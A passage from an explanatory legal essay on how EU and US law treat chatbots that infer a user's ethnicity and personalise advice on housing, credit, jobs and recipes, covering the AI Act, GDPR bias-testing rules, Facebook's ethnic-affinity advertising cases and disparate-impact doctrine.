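The last two columns differ because the ban lists race but not ethnic origin. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers biometric categorisation by any trait that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. The European Commission concludes in its draft that inferring ethnic origin from biometric data is high-risk, which means it is lawful under certain conditions.

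Oddly, a company could escape the ban by changing its label from "Black" to "Igbo", even though the second label reveals more about Ngozi. Equality law protects racial and ethnic origin together, and a court might refuse to separate them if the company used the ethnic label as a stand-in for race.

Some voice systems convert speech to text first and give the model only the transcript. The transcript keeps Ngozi's idioms but not her accent, so the case is close to typed text. In other systems, the model processes the sound itself, and her accent can affect the answer.

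The European Commission's examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce race from a person's voice. But the Act defines biometric categorisation systems by their purpose, and a general chatbot isn't built to deduce race. If Ngozi's accent changes the chatbot's answer without anyone having intended it, the ban probably doesn't apply. Under the GDPR, by contrast, whether data are sensitive doesn't depend on the company's aim.

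The definition also leaves out categorisation that is both "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. There is a good case for applying this exception to a program that sorts accents to understand speech, because voice mode would work badly without it, but not to one that uses accents to choose between egusi soup and pasta bake.

Typing rhythm matters less in practice because a chatbot usually receives only the finished message, though an app could record the timing of each key. The European Commission's draft describes a system that guesses customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise adverts. This is biometric categorisation, but it is neither banned nor high-risk, because gender is on neither list.

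The guidelines distinguish between skin colour and race in photographs. If Ngozi uploads a picture and asks which foundation would suit her, a system may categorise her skin tone, but it must not be designed to infer from her face that she is Black. Sorting people by their clothes or accessories isn't biometric, so a guess based on her headwrap is treated like one based on her recipes.

### Two bans that can reach typed text

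Two other bans in Article 5 don't depend on biometric data. One of them, Article 5(1)(a), prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, significant harm can be financial.

Suppose a company earns its highest commission on the worst credit card, and trains its chatbot to tell users with Nigerian names that this card is their best choice and to leave out the interest rate. That is a deceptive technique aimed at changing a decision. The harm probably wouldn't be significant if users paid a few extra euros a month, but it might be if they spent years in expensive debt. A list whose order shifts slightly because of associations in web text is a much weaker case.

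The advice about the job is unlikely to fall under this ban. The European Commission treats lawful persuasion as outside Article 5(1)(a), and telling Ngozi that her parents' wishes matter is an argument she can see and reject. The ban might apply if the company had designed the chatbot to play on her guilt until she gave up the job.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The preamble lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of those whose situation can make them vulnerable. This is the closest the Act comes to prohibiting harmful text-based personalization by ethnicity.

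But the system has to exploit a vulnerability that comes with the person's situation, and belonging to a minority isn't enough. Ngozi may have a good salary and a long credit history in Ireland, while someone who arrived from Lagos last month has no Irish credit history and may not know what loans normally cost. A chatbot could break Article 5(1)(b) if it inferred this from his messages and steered him towards a ruinous loan, but not by suggesting egusi soup to either of them.

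### Hiring, credit and profiling

High-risk systems are lawful, but their developers and users have extra duties. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The list is exhaustive and doesn't include recommending dinners or neighbourhoods.

The employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or targeting job adverts. When Ngozi asks whether to accept a job, the chatbot is advising her, not selecting anyone. If the foreign employer used the same model to rank applicants, that use would be high-risk.

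Ngozi's question about credit cards also falls outside Annex III in most cases. The credit entry covers systems that evaluate someone's creditworthiness or establish a credit score. The European Commission's draft excludes personalised marketing offers, as long as the system's classification of customers isn't used to assess their creditworthiness. A system that only sets prices is also outside the entry, even if it uses a credit score produced by someone else. So a bank's chatbot would be high-risk if it estimated from Ngozi's messages whether she could repay a loan, but not if it only listed a worse card first.

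Article 6(3) lets the developer of a system on the list avoid the high-risk category if the system does only limited work, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, looking for patterns in past decisions, or preparing for someone else's assessment. A program that sorts university applications by the level of degree applied for could qualify.

This exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that searches an employer's past hiring decisions for inconsistencies. The tool could normally be exempt, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A program that sorted job applications and noted which applicants seemed "family-oriented" would also lose the exemption.

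This rule applies only to systems already on the Annex III list, so profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. A recipe assistant can build a detailed profile of Ngozi's tastes without becoming high-risk, though it still has to comply with the GDPR.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, classification depends on how the developer presents the product. If the manuals, terms and advertising describe it as suitable for every purpose and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as intended for those uses too. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't help a company whose adverts show the chatbot screening CVs. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by Secure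 Privacy, a compliance firm.

The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data for bias and arranging human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

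If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

### What Ngozi has to be told

Article 50 does apply to ordinary chatbots. Developers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and wasn't postponed, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that machines can detect. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

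Under these two duties, Ngozi learns that a machine recommended the egusi soup or the credit card, but not that it inferred she was Nigerian or that Emma would have got a different list. Article 50 comes closer to requiring this for biometric systems, because organisations that use biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it. No such duty applies to a guess based on typed words, so people in Ngozi's position must rely on the GDPR's duty to inform them about profiling.

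The amended Act also changes who would investigate a complaint about a chatbot like ChatGPT. If the same company or group develops both the chatbot and the model behind it, the European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for enforcement, with some exceptions. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents that companies have to keep under the Act. But the Act requires little documentation for a chatbot that isn't high-risk, so this power may not help Ngozi find out what Emma was told.

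### Using ethnicity data to look for bias

Suppose the company itself wants to know whether users with a Nigerian background get a worse credit card at the top of their list. It needs to calculate

gap = share of users with a Nigerian background who see the worse card first − share of other users who do.

It can't calculate either share without knowing or estimating who belongs to which group. Deleting every ethnic label from its records would make the calculation impossible, and the answers would be no fairer because the model could still respond to names and dishes. But collecting the labels means processing the data that Article 9 of the GDPR restricts most.

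The ban on biometric categorisation already addresses this problem, because it doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission explains that labels can be needed to check whether a dataset represents every group. A developer could therefore label voice recordings by the speakers' background to test whether its program recognises speech in Nigerian accents as accurately as in Irish ones.

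Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the Act, deals with sensitive data more generally. The original Act let only the developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. A chatbot company or an Irish supermarket with a recipe assistant can now rely on it. For everyone newly covered, the bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Bias that gives Nigerian users worse credit card offers would meet this condition more easily than bias that gives them slightly odd recipe suggestions.

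The exception applies only if the processing is strictly necessary, a standard that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The company has to replace names with codes or protect the data in similar ways, limit their re-use by technical means, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and it must record why nothing else would have worked.

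For a chatbot, the hardest condition to meet may be that other data must be insufficient. In its study of names, OpenAI tested ChatGPT by swapping names in stored conversations, which didn't require knowing anyone's real ethnicity. A regulator could ask why that isn't enough. The company could reply that in Wang and colleagues' field study, invented names exaggerated the racial differences, so artificial tests can give wrong results for real users.

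The limit on re-use matters most to Ngozi. If the company records her as Nigerian to test its credit card lists, it can't use that record to choose a dinner for her. The ban on sharing also protects her, but it makes independent checks harder because outside researchers can't examine the data. A company that deletes its data after fixing a problem may soon have to collect it again, because companies keep updating their models.

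### Estimating race from a surname and an address

A company could ask users for their ethnicity and explain that it wants to test for bias. If they explicitly consented, it wouldn't need Article 4a to satisfy Article 9. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and those who distrust the company most are probably the least likely to answer.

American lenders and regulators have faced the same problem for decades. With some exceptions, US rules prevent lenders from asking applicants for credit other than mortgages about their race. Regulators looking for discrimination in car loans therefore estimated borrowers' race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had developed for studying health care. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname with figures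 on where people of each race live.

For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) · P(g | k).

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that area. The denominator sums over every race k so that the probabilities add up to 1.

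Take a surname whose bearers are 25% Black and 75% White, leaving out other groups to keep the example short. The area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The probability that someone with this surname who lives there is Black is

(0.25 × 4) / (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1) = 1 / 1.75 ≈ 0.57.

The surname alone gave 25%, and the address raises this to 57%. A label of "Black" would still be wrong for 43% of such people. Analysts can avoid labels by using the probabilities as weights, so that this customer counts as 0.57 of a person in the average for Black borrowers and 0.43 in the average for White ones. Many, but not all, of the errors about individuals then cancel out. The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. The weighted averages can also be wrong if, for example, lenders treat Black people in mostly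 White areas differently from Black people elsewhere.

The method would be of limited use for testing how a chatbot treats Ngozi in Chicago. Her surname and address might show that she is probably Black, but the usual census categories don't separate Nigerian Americans from other Black Americans. A chatbot that treated the two groups differently could still pass the test. Many chatbot companies also don't have their users' addresses.

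In Dublin, the company would first need figures on how surnames and addresses vary between ethnic groups. Ireland's census asks about ethnic group, but the censuses of some EU countries, including France, don't. An estimate of 57% attached to Ngozi's account would probably also be special category data, because the Court required little certainty in the pharmacist's case. The AI Act's biometric ban wouldn't apply, because a surname and an address aren't biometric data, but the company would need to rely on Article 4a or get her explicit consent.

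Article 4a permits such tests but doesn't require them. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but a company with an ordinary chatbot can choose not to. The company has some reason to avoid testing, because a test that showed its chatbot suggesting worse credit cards to Nigerian users would give Ngozi the evidence she now lacks.

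## Facebook's "ethnic affinity" audiences: different treatment by inferred race in US law

No federal statute gives Ngozi in Chicago the protection that Article 9 of the GDPR would give her in Dublin. A company can generally guess her ethnic origin and store the guess. Federal civil rights law applies only once the company treats her differently because of race or a related trait, and only in certain areas, such as housing, credit and employment. The closest American cases involve Facebook, which for years sorted users by inferred ethnicity so that advertisers could include or exclude them.

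### Adverts that skipped a group

Facebook didn't ask its users about their race. From about 2014, it gave some of them an "ethnic affinity", such as African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic, based on the pages and posts they had liked. In October 2016, journalists at ProPublica bought an advert aimed at people who were looking for a home and excluded all three groups. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although the Fair Housing Act bans housing adverts that indicate a racial preference. (The journalists' advert was in Facebook's housing categories but wasn't for an actual home.)

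A Facebook manager told the journalists that affinity wasn't the same as race and that advertisers had good reasons to exclude groups. For example, they might leave the Hispanic group out of a campaign in English to see whether one in Spanish worked better.

Two weeks later, Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using the categories in ads for housing, jobs and credit (Fortune, 2016), but the problem continued. The Markup (2021) described Facebook's changes over the following years as largely piecemeal, and noted that the company had long held advertisers responsible for obeying civil rights law.

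In March 2019, Facebook settled with several civil rights groups. It agreed to create a separate portal for housing, job and credit adverts, where advertisers couldn't target people by age, gender, "cultural affinity" or zip code, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

### When Facebook did the sorting itself

Nine days after that settlement, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2019), charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly by letting advertisers exclude people "interested in Hispanic culture" or exclude neighbourhoods by drawing a red line around them on a map. In a more novel part of the charge, HUD alleged that Facebook used its own software to group users with similar behaviour and assumed that they shared an interest in certain housing adverts. In HUD's view, this worked just like an advertiser deliberately excluding people by race.

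To see how that could happen, consider how Facebook chooses an advert. Each time it can show one to a user, it runs an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing adverts:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a particular user is to click or do something else the advertiser wants. If the prediction is higher for one racial group, that group will see the advert more often, even if the advertiser aimed it at everyone. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes an experiment with job adverts that had identical targeting. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, and adverts for taxi drivers reached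 one that was 75% Black.

The 2019 settlement did not cover this stage, as Claims Journal (2022) notes. In June 2022 the Justice Department took over HUD's case and sued Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, in what the department described as its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled at once. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, and agreed to build a system to even out who sees housing adverts. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether the sorting had been unlawful.

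### How Meta evens out its adverts

Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System. For each racial group g, it compares e(g), the group's share of all adverts shown to the people an advertiser wanted to reach, with d(g), its share of the showings of this particular advert:

variance = ½ Σ |e(g) − d(g)|.

Suppose Black users make up 20% of the first total, Hispanic users 20%, white users 50% and everyone else 10%. If the advert's shares are 10%, 15%, 65% and 10%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15. Meta would have to redirect 15% of the showings to remove the gap. The system redirects showings by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. It estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using the same method that American regulators have used to check car loans.

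In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that, by the end of that year, Meta had to keep the racial variance at or below 10% for 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical adverts, one with it and one without. It reduced the variance, but adverts reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that split an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group. The target is also flawed because it counts showings, not people. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, gives the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times, which has zero variance by gender. Meta could also meet the target by showing an advert less often to the group that had been seeing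 it most, without showing it to anyone new. A chatbot company that used this measure on its lists of neighbourhoods could similarly even out the groups by making some users' lists worse.

Court oversight of the system was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs it. The limits on advertisers appear to be still in place. In June 2026, Meta's instructions for developers still said that advertisers could not select gender for housing, job and finance adverts. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Meta's help page on such adverts hardly changed between 28 June and 1 August. But these pages cover what advertisers may select, not Meta's own predictions.

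### Two rulings on a platform's own choices

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman without life insurance, sued Facebook because she hadn't seen several insurance adverts. One had gone only to men aged 30 to 49. She also alleged that Facebook's software relied heavily on age and gender even when advertisers had restricted neither. The California Court of Appeal let her case, *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, go ahead under the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act in September 2023.

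That law covers only intentional discrimination by businesses, so Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and merely affected some groups more than others. The judges disagreed, saying that software that uses gender to decide who sees an advert isn't neutral, and that making adverts more relevant or profitable doesn't excuse it. A business may give a discount to anyone who brings a coupon or wears a certain colour of shirt, because any customer could do that, but it may not give customers a discount for being women.

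Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, objects that the judges treated publishing an advert like selling something in a shop, and overlooked that insurers routinely price life insurance by age and gender. The second objection is weaker for race, because insurers have no comparable accepted practice of using it. Ngozi's position also differs from Liapes's because Facebook required users to state their age and gender, whereas Ngozi has told the chatbot nothing about her ethnicity.

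A case in Washington, DC is closer to hers. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over adverts for colleges. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges racial discrimination in access to higher education on Facebook and Instagram. According to the group, Meta can infer users' race from their data, and its software disproportionately shows adverts for for-profit colleges to Black users and adverts for public universities to white users. A study by Princeton researchers had found this pattern even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

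In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia allowed the case to continue (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). The district's Human Rights Act bans discrimination based wholly or partly on "actual or perceived" race, and it covers online services, including free ones. Williams accepted that personalized adverts could be a service Meta provides to its users. She also accepted that Meta might be deceiving users if it promised them the most relevant adverts but chose those adverts partly by race. A chatbot company that advertises "answers tailored to you" could face the same accusation if it tailors them to a group rather than to the individual.

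Both rulings came before any trial, so the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Brody, who used to lead the legal team behind the Washington case, reads that ruling as accepting claims of both intentional discrimination and unjustified effects. That reading fits the outcome, but Williams wrote little about what it means for an algorithm's owner to intend something.

### Which statutes could cover a chatbot's reply

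The Californian and Washington laws are unusually broad. The main federal statutes each cover a narrower area.

| Statute | What it covers | Could it reach a chatbot's reply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair Housing Act | Selling, renting and financing homes, and related statements and adverts | Quite possibly, if the reply is about where to live |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Yes for a lender's chatbot; arguable for a general one |
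| Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places | Probably not |
| Title VI of the same Act | Programmes that receive federal funding | Only if such a programme provides the chatbot, as a university might |
| Title VII of the same Act | Employers, employment agencies and unions | Only if one of them uses it, for example to recruit |
| Section 1981, from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 | Making and performing contracts | Perhaps, if the user has an account |

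For credit cards, the main difficulty is deciding who counts as a creditor. Federal rules have long applied the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination to businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders. A chatbot company that earns commissions by sending users to card issuers fits this definition well. A company whose chatbot only names a few cards among answers on other topics has a better argument that it isn't in the business of referring applicants.

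Title II is hard to apply here because courts have usually read "place" to mean a physical place. In 2003, a federal judge in Virginia dismissed a Muslim man's complaint about abuse in AOL's chat rooms partly because a chat room isn't a physical place.

Section 1981 has no such limit, and it gives everyone the same right as white citizens to enjoy the benefits of a contract. Someone with a chatbot account has normally accepted the company's terms, which form a contract. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court let a professor born in Iraq sue for discrimination against Arabs, because the statute's protection against race discrimination covers ancestry and ethnic characteristics. The Court added that a claim based only on country of origin would fail. Ngozi would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot treated her differently because she is Black or Igbo, rather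 than because she is from Nigeria. Under the Fair Housing Act she could argue both, since it lists race and national origin.

### What counts as different treatment "because of" race

Disparate treatment usually depends on whether Ngozi would have got the same answer if her race had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Jin and colleagues use a similar formula to define implicit personalization. Under Section 1981, race must have made the difference, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). Under Title VII, it can be enough that race was one of an employer's motives.

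Companies rarely admit to using race, so courts often use a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an employment case. The person suing first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The company must then give a lawful reason for what it did, and the person tries to show that this reason is a pretext. Ngozi could begin by comparing how the company treated accounts that differed only in name. The company could reply that its model predicted she would like what she got, but that would be a weak reason if the prediction depended on her ethnicity.

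A good motive doesn't excuse a rule that openly uses a protected trait. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a battery maker had discriminated by sex when it barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, even though it did so to protect any children they might have. An accurate generalization doesn't excuse such a rule either. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court ruled against it because many individual women don't outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company couldn't defend giving a Nigerian user worse advice by proving that most Nigerian users like it.

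Those employers knew what their rules were, but a chatbot's developer may never have chosen to use ethnicity, and this is the hardest part of Ngozi's case. In *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that disparate treatment implies an awareness of race and a purpose to use it in making decisions. If the company built a feature to adapt answers to users' cultures, it had that awareness and purpose. But if its model learned an association from web text and nobody noticed, Ngozi would probably need a claim based on effects alone, a type of claim the federal government has been abandoning.

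A middle case is a company that tests its chatbot, finds that Nigerian names change the neighbourhoods it recommends, and does nothing. It could cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which was about Massachusetts's preference for veterans in public jobs. Legislators knew that nearly all veterans were men, but the Supreme Court held that knowing a rule will hurt a group isn't the same as adopting it for that reason. That rule, however, depended on military service. If tests show that the chatbot's answer depends on a guess about ethnicity, the company is knowingly running a system that sorts people by ethnicity, which looks much more like Johnson Controls than like the veterans' preference.

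### Proxies and mistaken guesses

A company can't avoid liability for discrimination by choosing not to learn people's race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court imagined a job application with a single box for applicants to tick if they are "either black or Catholic". An employer that rejected everyone who ticked it would be discriminating, even if it never learned which of the two an applicant was. A chatbot that keeps no ethnic labels could likewise treat people differently because of race.

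Acting on a feature that merely correlates with a protected trait is different from acting on the trait itself. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had allegedly fired a 62-year-old man just before he became entitled to a pension. The Court held that acting on someone's years of service isn't the same as acting on their age, but left open cases where an employer uses years of service because it assumes that long-serving workers are old. By that reasoning, a system may lawfully recommend a stew to everyone who likes stew, but it isn't neutral if it uses a taste for stew to pick out Nigerians. Facebook's distinction between affinity and race has the same problem. An advertiser who excluded the "African-American" affinity group was presumably trying to exclude African Americans, since nothing in the category's name suggested another reason.

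Names can also be proxies, and often are for race and ethnicity, as a federal appeals court observed in *El-Hakem v. BJY* (2005). A chief executive had insisted on calling an Arab employee "Manny" instead of Mamdouh, apparently because he thought clients would prefer a Western name. The court upheld a verdict against the executive under Section 1981.

The law is less settled when the guess about someone's race is wrong. In *EEOC v. WC&M Enterprises* (2007), a federal appeals court allowed a claim on behalf of a car salesman from India whose colleagues had abused him as if he were an Arab. But some federal trial judges have held that Title VII doesn't protect people whom an employer only perceives as members of a race. If the chatbot wrongly infers that Emma is Nigerian, she would have a stronger claim under Washington law, which expressly covers perceived race, than under some federal statutes.

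### Steering home buyers in Chicago

American estate agents once commonly showed Black and white buyers homes in different areas, a practice known as racial steering. One of the leading cases, *Gladstone, Realtors v. Village of Bellwood* (1979), began after a Chicago suburb and several of its residents sent Black and white people to estate agents to pose as buyers. The village and residents alleged that the agents steered Black buyers towards one integrated part of Bellwood and white buyers away from it. The Supreme Court held that the village could sue under the Fair Housing Act, and that residents could too if steering was changing the area where they lived.

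HUD's regulations have long treated it as steering when an agent discourages someone from living in an area because of race, for instance by telling them they wouldn't be comfortable with the neighbours. Restricting the buyer's choices in this way is enough, even if the agent never refuses to sell them anything.

When Ngozi asks which neighbourhoods would suit her, the chatbot does roughly what those agents did if it chooses them based on her name and her cooking. Models showed this pattern in Kantharuban and colleagues' laboratory tests, though in real accounts the clearest difference in neighbourhoods was between men and women. If the list always has five entries, each area added for its Nigerian community displaces another, even though a company might say that its chatbot is only adding areas.

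An estate agent arranges viewings of particular homes and earns a commission on a sale, while a general chatbot names areas and leaves Ngozi to search. A judge could decide that the chatbot's reply has too little to do with the sale or rental of a home for the Fair Housing Act to apply. That argument is much weaker if the chatbot also shows listings or books viewings. It is also less persuasive if the chatbot tells Ngozi she'd "feel more at home" in one district than another, because HUD's rules were written to stop this kind of remark.

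### Dinner and the job offer

Federal law barely applies to the egusi soup example. Title II of the Civil Rights Act would bar a restaurant from refusing to serve Ngozi because of race or national origin, but a chatbot isn't a restaurant, and federal housing and credit discrimination laws don't cover recipes.

Title VII doesn't apply if the chatbot tells Emma to consider her salary and Ngozi to consider her parents, even though the advice is about a job offer. The chatbot isn't Ngozi's employer or a union, and it isn't acting as an employment agency when it helps her think about an offer she already has. Title VII might apply if the company ran a service that matched users with employers and hid some vacancies from Ngozi.

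That leaves Section 1981. Ngozi could argue that, because of her ethnicity, she gets worse service than Emma under the same contract with the company. The argument is reasonable, but courts have often rejected similar ones from shoppers and diners who received slow or rude service but still got what they had paid for. The company would point out that Ngozi asked for advice and got some. As in Dublin, she would have to show that her advice was worse than Emma's, and her best chance would be to show a consistent difference in quality across many replies.

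### Four defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. In 2008, the federal appeals court in Chicago relied on it to dismiss a case against Craigslist over users' housing adverts with phrases such as "no minorities". Facebook made the same argument in the cases described above, with less success. The California judges held that using an algorithm to send or withhold adverts by age and gender makes Facebook more like a developer of the content. The ACLU (2023) had argued in its brief in that case that Liapes wasn't trying to hold Facebook liable for what a third party wrote. Williams used similar reasoning in Washington, where the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from the content of the colleges' adverts.

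The question is still open. Pillsbury, a law firm, criticized a similar federal ruling on housing adverts, *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), for making the law less predictable. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York had held that using algorithms to match content with users is part of ordinary publishing. But a chatbot company has a weaker claim than Facebook to this protection, because its model writes the reply. The company could argue that the names of the credit cards came from other people's web pages, but it would still have to explain why someone else was responsible for listing the worst card first.

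A company might also argue that its chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social networks' choices about what to include in their feeds as expression, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Whether a chatbot's words count as speech is disputed. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do.

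Even if they do, a 1973 Supreme Court case suggests that this defence would fail for credit and housing. The *Pittsburgh Press* newspaper printed job adverts in separate columns for men and women, and argued that the layout was an editorial decision. The Court upheld an order to stop, because the columns helped employers to discriminate illegally. Ordering a list of credit cards by the user's ethnicity is similar. Advice about parents and careers is much closer to opinion, and a law that set how much weight a company's advice must give to family duty would raise a serious free speech problem.

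To sue in federal court, Ngozi also needs a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists, but the Supreme Court held that people whose files the agency had never sent to anyone couldn't claim damages. A claim over a "Nigerian" label that the company stores but never uses would probably fail for the same reason.

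A missing recommendation is easier to count as harm if someone can show what was missing. In *Vargas*, a woman of Hispanic descent had searched for a home on Facebook beside a white friend who entered the same criteria. The friend saw more adverts, for homes in better areas, and the appeals court considered this enough to count as harm. In Liapes's case, Facebook argued that she might have received other adverts that were more valuable to her, but the judges said this was a factual dispute to settle later. Ngozi and Emma could compare their lists in the same way as Vargas and her friend, though they'd have to repeat the test to rule out chance.

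Finally, the company could say that it is giving people what they want. Brody answers this with two cases in which railways had defended worse service for Black passengers by pointing to low demand. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that it was "no answer to the particular passenger" that the railway served people like him on average. Those cases were about refusing service, which is more serious than a poor recommendation, but the same objection applies to using a group's average demand against one customer.

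If Ngozi herself writes that she wants to live near other Nigerians, the chatbot can reasonably act on that request. In 1990 the Bellwood court accepted that an estate agent who only follows customers' own preferences isn't treating them differently because of race. The chatbot shouldn't treat a prediction about Ngozi's preferences as a request, particularly if the prediction is based on her ethnicity. Ebadolahi recommends that platforms find out which opportunities users want to see instead of relying on their own idea of relevance. A chatbot can do this more easily than Facebook, by asking Ngozi whether "suit me" means a short journey to work or a shop that sells egusi.

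## The US retreat from disparate-impact claims since 2025, and the state laws that remain

Ngozi in Chicago will struggle to prove intent if a chatbot picked up an association from web text without anyone noticing. People who write in African American English will have the same difficulty if a model gives them different advice without ever guessing their race, as OLMo did. A disparate-impact claim might still succeed in both cases, but the federal government has been trying to eliminate such claims since April 2025.

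### From diplomas to credit cards

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, a power company in North Carolina kept its Black employees in the labour department, where the best job paid less than the worst job elsewhere. It then let them transfer only if they had a high school diploma or passed two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the company had never shown that the diploma or the tests measured anyone's ability to do the work.

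Later cases added a further step, and in 1991 Congress amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, to include disparate impact, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. The burden of proof now moves back and forth:

1. The person suing identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significantly worse result for a protected group.
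2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. In employment, it must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would serve the same purpose.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by five votes to four. A Dallas group had complained that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court warned that plaintiffs must show that a policy caused the statistical gap, and the group later lost in the trial court because it hadn't shown this.

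Suppose a chatbot shows a low-fee credit card to 60% of its White users and 42% of its Black users with similar finances. The ratio is

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The test is crude, partly because it ignores sample size. With only 50 users in each group, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, but with 500 in each group, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Rates of 98% and 80% also differ by 18 points, but their ratio is 0.82, which passes. Plaintiffs can also use data to prove disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review.

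An average across all Black users can hide harm to dialect speakers. If only half of the Black users write in African American English, and only they get the lower rate of 42%, the rate for all Black users is 51% and the ratio rises to 0.85. The chatbot would then pass the four-fifths test, though it would serve dialect speakers no better than before.

If Ngozi got past the first step, the company might say that its ranking predicts which card each user will choose. She could answer that ranking cards by fee and interest rate would help users find a good one and wouldn't depend on how they write. That reply is strong, and she could make it without knowing what the model inferred about anyone.

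### What the agencies did

On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order required agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. It also required the administration to review pending lawsuits and existing settlements based on disparate impact.

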